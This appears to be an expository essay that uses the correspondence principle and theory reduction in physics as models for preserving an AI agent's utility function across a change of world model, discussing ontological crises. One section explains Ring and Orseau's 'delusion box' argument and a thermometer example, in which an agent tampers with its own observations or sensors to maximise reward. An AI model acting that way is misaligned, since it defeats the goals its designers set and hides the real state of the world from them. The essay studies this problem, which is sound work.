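# The correspondence principle and intertheoretic reduction as models for preserving values across theories

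## What happens to a utility function when the world model is replaced

Physicists expect a new theory to reproduce the successes of the one it replaces. General relativity, for example, had to give Newton's results for gravity under conditions where astronomers had already found them accurate. Philosophers of science have generalized this expectation into what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bohr's Correspondence Principle* describes as a broad methodological principle for developing new theories. They have also studied reduction, the relation between the terms of an old theory, such as temperature, and the terms of its replacement, such as the motion of molecules.

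An agent's goals concern things in its model of the world, and the agent sometimes learns that this model is wrong. It is a question for both decision theory and the philosophy of science whether the goals can then carry over to a new model, as the successes of a physical theory carry over to its successor.

### Outcomes and utilities

A world model, or ontology, is the set of states, objects and laws that an agent uses to describe and predict the world. A chess program's world model contains a board, the pieces and the rules for moving them. A household robot's might contain rooms, furniture, people and some rough physics. The agent usually cannot observe the world's state directly and has to infer it from what it senses.

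An outcome is a way things may turn out, described in the terms of the world model. A utility function gives each outcome a number. The agent prefers the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent takes that act. In symbols, the expected utility of an act A is the sum of P(o given A) × U(o) over all outcomes o.

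The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. The walker may get wet (utility 0), stay dry but carry the umbrella (5), or stay dry with both hands free (10). Taking the umbrella guarantees the middle outcome, so its expected utility is 5. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella. The table repeats the calculation with two other sets of numbers.

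| | Original utilities | Original doubled, plus 20 | Same order, different gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| Dry, carrying the umbrella | 5 | 30 | 4 |
| Dry, hands free | 10 | 40 | 8 |
| Expected utility of taking the umbrella | 5 | 30 | 4 |
| Expected utility of leaving it | 4 | 28 | 4.4 |

The second column changes the zero and the unit, as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does, and the advice stays the same. It would stay the same for any probabilities. Multiplying every utility by a positive number a and adding b turns each act's expected utility E into aE + b, because the probabilities sum to 1, so the acts keep their order. The third column ranks the three outcomes exactly as before, but now the walker should leave the umbrella at home, because the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes have changed. Getting wet used to be as far below the middle outcome as free hands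 were above it, and now it is only half as far.

The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities reflect the agent's preferences, and one can measure them by offering gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose the traveller is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility is then three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, which is 3/4 on a scale from 0 to 1 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Anyone who compares an agent's utilities before and after a change therefore has to compare these proportions, because the raw numbers may differ only in scale.

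Arbital's *Utility function*, an entry on a reference site for mathematics and AI, warns against reading "utility" as a substance that the agent tries to collect: an agent that assigns a high utility to chocolate ice cream wants the ice cream, and the number records how strongly it prefers ice cream to other things. So when the ice cream, or whatever else the agent wants, is no longer in its world model, the agent has no separate quantity called utility to pursue instead.

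### The ontological crisis

The outcomes "wet" and "dry, hands free" presuppose a walker, an umbrella and weather. A utility function over these outcomes assigns values only to them, so they make up its domain. Ordinary learning causes no problem because it leaves the domain unchanged. A walker who hears a bad forecast raises the probability of rain and recalculates, using the same list of outcomes. Problems arise when the agent stops describing the world in terms of those outcomes.

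*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes this problem for artificial agents. To assign utilities by hand to the states of an ontology, a programmer has to understand it, which is likely for an ontology the programmer designed but much less so for one the agent learned from experience. But an agent that can never change its ontology will not be very powerful, so a natural plan is to start it with an ontology that people understand and let it move to better ones. After the move, the agent predicts the results of its actions in terms of the new ontology, while its utility function still takes states of the old one as inputs. The utility function then refers to a world model that the agent no longer believes, which de Blanc called an ontological crisis. Until the crisis is resolved, the agent cannot plan, because it has no way to rank the futures it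 foresees.

De Blanc's example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. In the classical model, atoms are objects with positions and velocities, and the temperature depends on how they move. To score a state of the world, the agent finds the atoms inside the region, calculates the temperature from their motion, and checks how far it is from the target. If the agent adopts a quantum model, this calculation fails at its first step, because the agent can no longer find the atoms. Quantum mechanics does not give a particle a definite position and a definite velocity at the same time. As de Blanc observed, atoms are also not fundamental in a quantum worldview, so the new ontology may not refer to them at all.

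Quantum physics has a notion of temperature, but physicists had to draw on a great deal of knowledge about heat to work out which quantum quantity to call temperature. A function that maps classical states to numbers contains none of that knowledge. De Blanc's example is a mild one because a translation exists and the agent merely lacks it, whereas for many other goals nobody has a translation.

In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house, using a world model of everyday objects that obey high-school physics. A prankster replaces this model with one based on modern particle physics. The utility function is written to take a list of objects with shapes and colours, so it returns an error when it receives something else, and the robot's controlling program crashes.

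Dai suggested that people do not break down when they learn particle physics because they never adopt it as their basic model of the world. In everyday thought, a person treats the self, other people and inert matter as basic kinds of thing, and treats pain as a label attached to a person. Physics has none of these categories. People keep the everyday model, leave their preferences attached to it, and occasionally use the formulas of physics to make better predictions, so they never have to decide which patterns of particles amount to pain. Dai doubted that this would keep working in a future where people have many copies of themselves or merge into groups with no clear boundary between one person and the next, because the everyday categories would then fail too.

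The term "ontological crisis" is easy to stretch too far. *Ontological Crisis*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear human case. Dai disagreed, arguing that a world of people and matter is hardly different from a world of gods, people and matter, since it is just the special case with zero gods. Dai seems to be right if the term is used in de Blanc's sense. Losing faith may be shattering, and it may take away the reason for much of what a person did, but most of the old outcomes can still be ranked, whereas the coin-collecting robot has lost all of its old outcomes.

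### Why not give the agent goals about its own senses?

A designer could avoid these problems by defining the utility function over sequences of sensory inputs rather than over the outside world. Whatever an agent comes to believe about atoms, its sensors keep giving it the same kinds of signal. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, works this way. It tries to maximize the numbers that arrive through a reward channel, and no change in its beliefs about the world can leave those numbers undefined.

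De Blanc found this unsatisfactory. People build agents because they want certain changes in the environment, and any signal the agent receives is only a proxy for those changes, which the agent may try to manipulate. An agent meant to keep a thermometer reading at 20 degrees can succeed by heating or cooling the thermometer, whatever happens to the room.

Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reviews a more formal version of this worry by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau. They gave an agent access to a "delusion box", which sits between the agent and its environment and can turn any observation into any other. With the box, the agent can receive the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Without it, the agent earns some lower average, say 0.8. If p is the agent's probability that the box exists, trying to use the box is worth at least p. Doing without it is worth at most 0.8p + (1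 − p), where the second term assumes the agent gets full reward if there is no box. Using the box is therefore the better choice once p exceeds five sixths, and an agent that explores its surroundings can bring p as close to 1 as needed. Hibbard notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments fall short of complete proofs. But their reasoning does not depend on how the agent forms its beliefs, so a better world model would not remove the incentive to use the box.

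Hibbard's remedy was to compute utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from everything it has done and observed, then evaluates the state of the world according to that model. Hibbard compared this with his concern for his dogs. When they were out of sight in the kitchen, he judged from what he believed about them that they were reasonably happy. He did not want to fool himself, since a false belief would do the dogs no good. He worked through two examples in which artificial agents of this kind do not delude themselves, but gave no general proof.

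Hibbard acknowledged a drawback to this remedy. The designer must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, and so can only supply specifications, such as a description and some pictures of a person, and hope that they will match some structure in the model once it exists. If they match nothing, the agent fails or keeps searching for something that fits. This raises de Blanc's problem again in a different way. Goals about sensory inputs survive any change of world model but reward self-deception, while goals about the world avoid the self-deception but require the agent to find their objects in whatever model it currently holds. De Blanc accepted the risk that the agent might not find them, and tried to translate goals between models using an admittedly ad hoc procedure that matches the models' states by how they behave.

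### A proposal from physics

Physicists have changed their ontology several times and kept most of what they had learned. *Egan's Theorem*, a post on LessWrong, lists some examples. Relativity had to agree with Newtonian gravity where Newtonian gravity worked, and statistical mechanics had to reproduce the fluid theory of heat, even though there is no such fluid in statistical mechanics. Each case has a predecessor, a successor, and an old domain, which is the range of conditions under which the predecessor worked well.

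A successor theory must reproduce its predecessor's successes. The proposal to be tested is that a successor utility function must likewise reproduce its predecessor's utilities wherever the old world model worked.

For de Blanc's agent, the old domain would include ordinary rooms full of air. If the agent preferred such a room at 20 degrees to the same room at 30 before it learned quantum mechanics, it should still do so afterward, however it now describes the air. Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a similar comparison between physics and values in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*.

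The proposal raises three independent questions: whether the requirement is coherent, how much it settles, and why anyone should accept it.

Requiring the new utility function to agree with the old one may be incoherent, because two functions can agree only on inputs they share. Newton's theory and Einstein's both predict where a planet will appear in the sky, so an astronomer can compare the predictions. But the old utility function takes classical states as inputs, and the new one takes quantum states. To compare them, someone must first decide which quantum states count as "the room at 20 degrees", and success in prediction may not be enough to settle that. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that two models can make exactly the same predictions and have radically different internal structures.

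Even if someone finds a way to make the comparison, the requirement might settle very little. A commenter on Dai's essay argued that if the coin-collecting robot only has to keep gathering change in its original surroundings, a great many new utility functions will qualify. One might value small metal discs, another legal tender, and a third whatever the owner likes to find in the jar by the door. All three could send the robot after the same coins inside the house, but they would value a foreign coin or a worthless token differently.

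The third question, why anyone should accept the requirement, is easy to answer in physics. A new theory of gravity that gets the planets' orbits wrong is false, and astronomers can show this by observation. But an agent that loses all interest in temperature when it adopts quantum mechanics makes no false prediction by doing so, and no measurement will correct it. Dai allowed that human values may have no acceptable translation at all. People dislike arbitrary moral choices and would want a principled method of translation, but evolution put their everyday world model together piecemeal, and there may be no principled method that fits it.

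## The correspondence principle in physics

The term "correspondence principle" comes from Niels Bohr's work on the atom. It now refers to the idea that a successor theory must reproduce its predecessor's results, but Bohr used it for something narrower. His model of hydrogen shows how two theories that describe the world very differently can yield the same numbers.

### Bohr's hydrogen atom

In 1913 Bohr proposed that the electron in a hydrogen atom can occupy only certain orbits, or stationary states, which he numbered outward from the nucleus (n = 1, 2, 3, ...). Classical electrodynamics rules out such an atom, because a circling electron should radiate continuously, lose energy and spiral into the nucleus. In Bohr's model the electron radiates only when it jumps from one stationary state to another. The light has a single frequency, equal to the energy difference between the two states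 divided by Planck's constant, h.

In the classical theory, an electron's motion determines the frequencies of the light it emits. Any motion that repeats f times a second is a sum of simple oscillations, called harmonics, with frequencies f, 2f, 3f and so on. A classical electron would emit light at all these frequencies at once, whereas Bohr's electron emits one frequency per jump.

Bohr nevertheless found three relations between jumps and harmonics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three readings of his principle according to which relation the reader takes it to be. If τ is the number of states that the electron drops in a jump, the readings are these:

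- On the frequency reading, the light from a jump of τ states has nearly the frequency of the τth harmonic when n is large.
- On the intensity reading, the probability of a jump of τ states is nearly proportional to the square of the τth harmonic's amplitude when n is large. This probability determines how bright the line is in the spectrum.
- On the selection-rule reading, a jump of τ states can occur if and only if the electron's orbit contains a τth harmonic, whether n is large or small.

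The frequency relation is easy to check for a jump of one state. The energy of state n in hydrogen is −A/n², where A is the energy needed to free the electron from the lowest state. A jump from n to n−1 therefore gives light of frequency

(A/h) × [1/(n−1)² − 1/n²] = (A/h) × (2n−1)/[n²(n−1)²].

The electron in state n orbits 2A/(hn³) times per second. The ratio of the light's frequency to this orbital frequency is n(2n−1)/[2(n−1)²].

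| Starting state n | Frequency of the light (Hz) | Frequency of the orbit (Hz) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.47 × 10¹⁵ | 8.22 × 10¹⁴ | 3 |
| 10 | 7.72 × 10¹² | 6.58 × 10¹² | 1.17 |
| 100 | 6.68 × 10⁹ | 6.58 × 10⁹ | 1.015 |

The ratio approaches 1 because both frequencies measure how steeply the energy changes with n. In classical mechanics, the frequency of an orbit is the rate at which its energy changes with its action, which for a circular orbit is 2π times the angular momentum. Bohr's quantum condition sets the action to nh, so the orbital frequency is the slope of the energy curve at n, divided by h. The frequency of the light is the drop in energy from n to n−1, also divided by h. The slope and the drop differ at small n, where the curve bends sharply within one step, but become nearly equal at large n, where the curve is almost straight.

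The selection rule also applies when n is small. If an orbit has only a first and a third harmonic, an electron in state 100 can jump to state 99 or state 97 but never to state 98. In lectures in 1922, Bohr applied the same idea to two visible lines of hydrogen, a red one from the jump 3 to 2 and a green one from the jump 4 to 2. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he called the green line the octave of the red. A musical octave doubles the frequency, while the green line has only 1.35 times the frequency of the red. Bohr knew that the numbers did not match, but he meant that a jump of two states corresponds to the second harmonic even at values of n where the frequencies disagree.

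### From Bohr's principle to the textbook principle

Bohr named the principle in a 1920 lecture, which reappeared in a book of three essays, *The Theory of Spectra and Atomic Constitution* (1922). Historians still disagree about which relation he meant. Max Jammer favoured the frequency relation, Olivier Darrigol the intensity relation, and Alisa Bokulich the selection rule. Jammer also doubted that Bohr had ever settled on one meaning.

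They do agree about what Bohr did not mean. His collaborator Léon Rosenfeld remarked to him that the principle was about quantum and classical predictions agreeing in the limit. Bohr protested that this was not a principle, only "an obvious requirement for the theory". He also denied that the two theories become more alike as n grows. Even at n = 100, on his view, the classical account of how an atom radiates is wrong, because each jump still produces light of one frequency. Only the statistics of many atoms match the classical spectrum.

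The name came to mean the obvious requirement anyway. Max Born's 1933 textbook called it Bohr's principle that the new mechanics must agree with classical mechanics wherever experience had confirmed the classical laws, and must turn into classical mechanics for large masses and orbits. Textbooks still use the name roughly this way. LibreTexts' *Atomic Spectroscopy and the Correspondence Principle* defines it as the agreement of classical and quantum predictions for large quantum numbers, and *The Birth of Quantum Mechanics* (2025) describes it as a bridge between the old physics and the new. According to *An Introduction to the Foundations and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2026), the principle holds for every interpretation of quantum mechanics and underlies the expectation that large objects behave classically, though engineers building large quantum devices continue to test its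 limits.

### Post's general correspondence principle

*Correspondence, Invariance and Heuristics* (1971), by the philosopher of science Heinz Post, applied the requirement to every new theory. Post's general correspondence principle is that an acceptable new theory should explain its predecessor's success by "degenerating" into that predecessor under the conditions where tests had confirmed the older theory well. He offered this both as a description of the past three hundred years of science and as a rule for judging new theories, and he advised discarding those that broke it.

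Hartmann (2002), in *On correspondence*, a review of essays on Post's work, writes the principle as a formula:

S* = T(L|Q)

Here S is the old theory, and S* is its well-confirmed part. L is the new theory. Q is a condition, such as low speed, that restricts the new theory to the old theory's domain, and L|Q is the new theory under that restriction. T is a translation, needed because the two theories may use different vocabularies. The formula means that restricting the new theory to the old domain and translating the result into the old theory's terms gives the well-confirmed part of the old theory.

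Scientists have to work out each of these ingredients. The extent of S* is always a conjecture, because later tests may show that the old theory worked less widely than people thought. Post conceded that the successful part of S can look smaller from the standpoint of L than from that of S. The translation may take more than matching terms one to one. Q may have several parts. For Newtonian gravity, *From Grounding to Stabilisation* (2026) gives two: speeds must be far below the speed of light c, and the gravitational potential divided by c² must be far below 1 (at the surface of the Sun it is about two millionths). The same paper treats a change of theory as an audit, in which scientists widen the range of conditions and check which observed patterns stay approximately the same.

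Kinetic energy, the energy a body has because it moves, provides a worked case. Let S be Newtonian mechanics, L special relativity and Q the condition that the speed v is small compared with c. Let T translate relativity's "rest mass" as Newton's "mass", although philosophers dispute whether the two words mean the same. Newton's formula for the kinetic energy is ½mv². Relativity gives (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). For speeds below c, one can expand this as

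½mv² × [1 + ¾(v/c)² + smaller terms].

As v/c shrinks, the bracket approaches 1 and leaves Newton's formula.

| Speed | Newton's value (in units of mc²) | Relativity's value (in units of mc²) | Relativity ÷ Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01c | 0.00005 | 0.000050004 | 1.000075 |
| 0.1c | 0.005 | 0.005038 | 1.0076 |
| 0.9c | 0.405 | 1.294 | 3.2 |

Even the slowest speed in the table, about 3,000 kilometres a second, is a hundred times the Earth's orbital speed. Newton's formula was therefore extremely accurate for everything astronomers and engineers had used it for.

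The old theory's domain has no sharp boundary in this example. Newton's formula is usable up to about 0.115c for someone who tolerates an error of one per cent, but only up to about 0.0012c for someone who tolerates one part in a million. The right tolerance depends on how precisely people could measure and what they wanted the numbers for, and neither theory specifies it.

### Where the principle breaks down

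Dardashti, Fischer and Harlander (2025), in *The life cycle of scientific principles*, argue that putting a principle into mathematical form makes it easier to test, because it becomes clearer which theories satisfy it. Bohr's principle is one of their examples, since it can be written as a numerical relation between quantum and classical frequencies. Stating correspondence precisely has exposed several cases in which it fails.

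Hans Radder pointed out in 1991 that E = m₀c², which gives the energy of a particle with rest mass m₀, does not reduce to any classical law at low speed. Relativity gives a slow body a total energy of about m₀c² + ½m₀v². As v goes to zero, the second term vanishes, but the first is unchanged and has no Newtonian counterpart. For a one-kilogram stone, that first term is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. Newtonian physicists didn't need it because their calculations used only differences in energy, and a constant cancels out of a difference. Hartmann's equals sign is therefore too strong even in the most favorable case, because the restricted successor contains both the old theory's successes and new claims about the old domain.

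Liboff (1984), in *The correspondence principle revisited*, disputed the textbook statement that quantum mechanics reduces to classical mechanics as the quantum number n goes to infinity. His counterexamples were a particle in a cubical box and a rigid rotating body. A particle of mass m bouncing along one side of a box of width a has energy proportional to n². A drop from state n to n−1 emits light of frequency (2n−1)h/(8ma²), while the particle bounces with frequency 2nh/(8ma²). The ratio of the two approaches 1 as n grows, just as in hydrogen, but the spectra still don't match. Neighbouring frequencies in the box stay h/(4ma²) apart however large n becomes, whereas in hydrogen they crowd together and approach the continuous range that the classical theory allows.

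The gap does close if h goes to zero instead. Nobody can change Planck's constant, so this limit is a way of describing systems for which h is negligible. For an electron in a box one nanometre wide, the gap is about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ hertz, which is in the infrared. For a one-gram marble in a ten-centimetre box, it is about 1.7 × 10⁻²⁹ hertz, far too small to detect. Ghazi Hassoun and Donald Kobe later proposed taking both limits together, with n growing and h shrinking while their product stays fixed. Liboff's result does not challenge the everyday success of classical mechanics, but it shows that a claim about what happens "in the limit" is incomplete unless it specifies which limit.

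Sometimes a new theory includes part of the old one, so no limit is needed to recover that part. *Quantum aspects of the classical Maxwell's equations in free space* (2025) makes this point with Newton's first law, which took over Galileo's principle of inertia. On this account, the general correspondence principle forbids a new theory from contradicting the old theory's correct predictions.

Post thought that quantum mechanics, the theory for which Bohr devised the correspondence principle, was the one clear violation of the principle's general form. He held that nobody could establish a general correspondence between quantum and classical mechanics, and he attributed this to a fault in quantum mechanics, which he suspected was incomplete. Dardashti and colleagues use the term "elevation" for scientists' giving a claim the status of a principle, which partly protects it from challenge. Post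 took this protection unusually far, since, as Hartmann observes, following his rule would mean rejecting the best theory physicists have.

Others have drawn milder conclusions. Radder thought the general principle does apply to quantum and classical mechanics. Nancy Cartwright argued that the two theories deal with separate classes of phenomena, in which case neither has to reproduce the other. Hartmann believes that most physicists expect quantum mechanics to cover the classical phenomena in principle and attribute the missing derivations to difficult computation. Physicists have kept looking for cases where correspondence might fail, particularly in chaotic systems, where tiny differences grow quickly. Wojciech Zurek argued that correspondence would fail without decoherence, the process by which contact with the surroundings suppresses quantum effects.

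Another kind of failure is a Kuhn loss, named after the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, in which the new theory fails to explain or predict something that the old one did. In one of Kuhn's examples, eighteenth-century chemists explained why metals resemble one another by supposing that they all contain phlogiston, a substance released in burning. Chemists lost this explanation when they replaced phlogiston theory with the chemistry of oxygen. Post claimed that no such losses occur. In Hartmann's notation, he claimed that all of S* also lies within L*, the well-confirmed part of the successor.

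The claim is hard to defend without a rule for which losses count. The philosopher Larry Laudan listed many apparent losses, including the equant, a device by which Ptolemy let the planets move at uneven speeds. Copernicus dropped it, so Laudan denied that Ptolemy's astronomy could be a limiting case of Copernicus's. In *To What Physics Corresponds*, Saunders (1993) conceded that one can always find some theorem or explanation with no exact counterpart in the successor, but asked whether the loss matters. He pointed out that Ptolemy's epicycles, circles whose centres move along other circles, survive in mathematics. A planet's position on a system of epicycles is a sum of steadily rotating terms, an early form of the sum of harmonics that Bohr later used for the electron. Saunders also argued that nobody had ever given a satisfactory mechanical explanation of light in terms of the ether,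 the medium that was supposed to carry it, so physicists lost no such explanation when they abandoned the ether.

Hartmann objected that Saunders seemed to count as significant only those parts of a theory that had survived. The objection is fair, since Post's claim becomes empty if "significant" just means "preserved". A useful criterion has to identify in advance which parts must survive.

### Seven kinds of correspondence

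Hartmann concluded that no single principle describes how successive theories are related, and drew up a preliminary list of relations that may hold between them. Two theories can be related in several of these ways at once.

| Kind | What carries over | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Words or concepts of the old theory | "Mass" in Newtonian mechanics and relativity |
| Numerical | The values of some quantities | The spectrum of hydrogen in Bohr's model and in modern quantum mechanics |
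| Observational | What observers should expect to see under stated conditions | A ball bouncing between two walls, in David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics |
| Initial or boundary condition | A result of one theory, used as a starting assumption in another | Successive theories of the origin of life |
| Law | An equation, usually as an approximation | Kinetic energy at low speed |
| Model | A simplified system that the new theory also uses | The harmonic oscillator, an idealized mass on a spring |
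| Structure | Mathematical form | The symmetries of space and time in relativity and in Newtonian mechanics |

Hartmann thinks Post probably had law correspondence in mind. Law correspondence implies numerical correspondence, because two theories with nearly the same equation give nearly the same values. Structural correspondence does not, since the mathematical form of a theory may be far removed from anything measurable. We learn little about the world from numerical correspondence, since theories can reach the same values from very different assumptions, as Bohr's model and modern quantum mechanics do for the hydrogen spectrum.

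Observational correspondence preserves an old theory's predictions, but not necessarily its description of the world. Einstein complained that Bohm's theory does not recover the classical account of a ball bouncing between two walls. Arthur Fine replied that the theory does recover what people would observe if they looked at the ball under well-defined conditions. Whether that is enough depends on whether one wants to keep the classical description of the ball's motion or only the predictions.

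### Why a successor has to agree with its predecessor

Listing the relations does not explain why theories should have to satisfy them. Shaffer (2008), in *Re-formulating The Generalized Correspondence Principle*, looked for a justification and found none adequate. He read the principle as a rule for building theories, under which a new theory should be the smallest revision of the old one that removes the old theory's conflict with the data.

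Shaffer considered two defences of this rule. Michael Friedman, drawing on W. V. O. Quine, treated such rules as part of what makes an activity science. Shaffer answered that this makes the rule a convention, which scientists have often broken. The other defence is that well-confirmed information is valuable, so nobody should discard it unnecessarily. Shaffer argued that concepts change from theory to theory, and often only the equations and constants survive. An equation whose symbols have no interpretation makes no claim that an experiment could confirm, so the surviving parts cannot be the well-confirmed information that the rule was supposed to protect. Hartmann had suggested another defence, that correspondence makes a body of beliefs more coherent, but had not worked it out in detail.

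Mathematicians follow a similar rule, though no data force them to. *Is Bohr's Correspondence Principle just Hankel's Principle of Permanence?* (2023) argues that Bohr had this rule in mind when he called quantum theory a "rational generalization" of classical physics. In his 1867 version, Hermann Hankel held that mathematicians who extend the number system should keep the old rules of calculation as far as possible. For example, a(b + c) = ab + ac holds for positive whole numbers, and mathematicians kept it for negative and complex numbers. Hankel thought the rules were arbitrary as long as they were consistent, but that a system with no application would be empty. He also warned that some rules cannot be kept in every extension. In the quaternions, which extend the complex numbers, ab and ba can differ.

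Physicists have a stronger reason to want agreement, one that does not depend on respect for old theories. The observations that confirmed the old theory are still data after it is rejected, so its successor has to fit them too. If both theories' predictions lie within some margin ε of the observed values, the two sets of predictions differ by at most 2ε. The theories agree in the old domain because both fit the same observations. Eli Zahar, whom Shaffer quotes, came close to this argument when he wrote that the principle serves to preserve "all empirically ascertained knowledge".

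This also provides the criterion missing from the dispute over Kuhn losses. A successor conflicts with the data if it gets a confirmed prediction wrong, but not if it drops the equant or the ether and still predicts what astronomers and physicists observed. Relativity could give more than three times Newton's kinetic energy at 0.9c because no confirmed measurement supported Newton's value there. Where the predecessor had already failed, agreeing with it would be a fault. Newtonian gravity left a drift in Mercury's orbit of about 43 seconds of arc per century unexplained, and general relativity gained support by differing from it on that point.

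The argument does not require correspondence between theories that cover different phenomena. Hartmann described physicists trying to explain high-temperature superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in certain materials at unusually high temperatures. Some stayed close to the established theory of ordinary superconductors, while others proposed models that do not reduce to it in any limit. A model that covers only the new materials does not have to reproduce the established theory's results for ordinary superconductors. In *Closed Theories, Falsificationism and Non-Cumulative Progress*, Firsova, Bilorus and Aksom (2020) go further, arguing that correspondence is important but not necessary for scientific progress, because science also advances when people discover a new domain and a theory that fits it.

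Observations are finite, and the old domain includes conditions that nobody has tested, such as the fall of tomorrow's apples. Extending the requirement to these conditions means assuming that nature will behave in them as it did in the tested cases. Post acknowledges this reliance on induction in his subtitle, *In Praise of Conservative Induction*.

The argument also assumes that both theories are tested against the same observations. Firsova and colleagues hold that a theory determines in advance what scientists can observe. If this were always true, defenders of a successor theory could redescribe any inconvenient data. Post assumed only that the two theories refer to at least some events that people can identify as the same. That is plausible for the position of a planet among the stars on a given night, which astronomers can record without settling what gravity is. Shaffer's objection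 about uninterpreted equations also has little force here, because the observations can carry over even when the concepts in the equations do not.

This justification supports much less than the rule Shaffer examined. It gives physicists a reason to keep fitting the observations that the old theory fitted, but not to keep as much of the old theory as possible. Without such observations, it would give no reason for the new theory to agree with the old one about anything.

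## Bridge laws and reduction between theories

Hartmann's formula for Post's principle includes a translation from the new theory's vocabulary into the old one's. The translation was easy for kinetic energy, because relativity and Newtonian mechanics both have a term "mass". Other pairs of theories share fewer terms. Thermodynamics, the theory of heat and work, has laws about temperature, a term that does not appear in Newton's laws of motion. In *The Structure of Science* (1961), the philosopher Ernest Nagel stated the conditions for deriving one theory's laws from another's in such cases.

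Nagel called a reduction homogeneous if the reduced theory has no terms that the reducing theory lacks. Rosaler (2013), in *Theory Reduction in Physics*, gives the example of Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which concern only distances and times, as Newton's theory of gravitation also does. In a heterogeneous reduction some terms are missing, and a term missing from the premises of a derivation cannot simply turn up in its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* quotes the two conditions that Nagel therefore imposed:

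- Connectability: additional assumptions link each missing term to terms of the reducing theory.
- Derivability: with the help of these assumptions, all the laws of the reduced theory follow logically from the reducing theory.

Philosophers now call the linking assumptions bridge laws.

### Deriving the gas law

The standard example is the ideal gas law, pV = NkT. Here p is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, N the number of molecules, T the absolute temperature, and k Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Experimenters can check how pressure, volume and temperature vary together without assuming anything about how molecules move. The kinetic theory, by contrast, treats a gas as a crowd of tiny particles that obey Newton's laws and lose no energy when they collide. Tešić (2019), in *Confirmation and the Generalized Nagel-Schaffner Model of Reduction*, goes through the derivation,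 which with the first step filled in runs as follows:

1. Take a box of length L whose end wall has area A. A molecule of mass m that hits the wall at speed vₓ bounces back at the same speed, which gives the wall momentum 2mvₓ. It returns after a round trip of 2L, which takes a time 2L/vₓ. Its average force on the wall is therefore mvₓ²/L.
2. Pressure is force divided by area, and A × L is the volume. Adding up all N molecules gives p = Nm⟨vₓ²⟩/V, where the angle brackets mean an average over the molecules.
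3. The molecules have no preferred direction, so ⟨vₓ²⟩ is one third of ⟨v²⟩, the average squared speed in all directions together. This gives pV = ⅓Nm⟨v²⟩.
4. The kinetic energy E of a molecule is ½mv², so pV = ⅔N⟨E⟩.

The last equation is pure mechanics and contains no temperature. It turns into the gas law if one adds the bridge law

(3/2)kT = ⟨E⟩.

At 300 kelvin, about the temperature of a warm room, the mean kinetic energy of a molecule is 1.5 × 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300, or about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A litre of helium at that temperature and atmospheric pressure contains about 2.4 × 10²² atoms, with a total kinetic energy of roughly 150 joules.

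Another reason to match temperature with mean kinetic energy does not depend on the gas law. Two bodies left in contact reach the same temperature, so the molecular quantity that corresponds to temperature should become equal too. Tešić, following Richard Feynman's lectures, imagines two gases separated by a sliding piston. The piston moves until the pressures are equal, but the mean kinetic energies can still differ, because a few fast molecules on one side can balance many slow ones on the other. Individual impacts keep the piston jittering, which transfers energy between the gases until their mean kinetic energies match. The speeds need not match. At 300 kelvin, helium atoms typically move at about 1,370 metres a second, and argon atoms, which are ten times as heavy, at about 430.

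This derivation recovers one law of thermodynamics, but a full reduction would also have to recover the second law, which implies that heat does not flow by itself from a colder body to a hotter one. Dizadji-Bahmani (2012) examined two recent derivations of the second law from statistical mechanics, which applies probability to large numbers of particles, and judged both only partially successful. The standard example of reduction is therefore part of a larger reduction that physicists have not completed.

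### Old laws that turn out false

Thermodynamics and the kinetic theory describe a gas at different scales, and scientists still use both. *Another 100 Years of Quantum Interpretation?* (2025) distinguishes inter-level reductions, such as the one between these two theories, from intra-level reductions, which connect an older theory with its successor. An agent that replaces its world model needs at least an intra-level reduction, in which the old laws are often strictly false.

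Paul Feyerabend pressed this objection in 1962. Nagel had used Galileo's law of falling bodies as an example of a homogeneous reduction. Galileo took the acceleration of a falling body to be constant, but Feyerabend pointed out that it varies slightly in Newton's theory (recounted in Drago 2020, *From the two notions of paradigm and reduction between theories*). At the foot of a 100-metre tower, it is about three parts in 100,000 greater than at the top. This tiny difference rules out a strict derivation, because Newton's theory contradicts Galileo's law and a consistent theory cannot entail what it contradicts.

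Feyerabend also argued that terms change their meaning between theories. Classical thermodynamics defines temperature using Carnot cycles, the cycles of an idealized heat engine, and connects it with a second law that has no exceptions. In statistical mechanics, the second law is only overwhelmingly probable. If the exceptionless law is part of what "temperature" means, no term for a statistical quantity can have the same meaning, and no bridge law can capture the old concept. This argument relies on a demanding view of meaning, in which even a small correction to a law changes the meaning of its terms. However, physicists did revise their concept of temperature, and they now use the term "statistical thermodynamics" in their textbooks.

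Kenneth Schaffner built such revisions into the account of reduction. On his view, scientists use the new theory to derive a corrected version of the old one, which must predict more accurately than the original and be "strongly analogous" to it. The new theory must also explain why the original worked as well as it did. For falling bodies, the corrected law gives an acceleration of GM/r², where G is the gravitational constant, M the Earth's mass and r the distance from its centre. Since r hardly changes during a fall from a tower, Galileo's law was very nearly right for the falls he could study.

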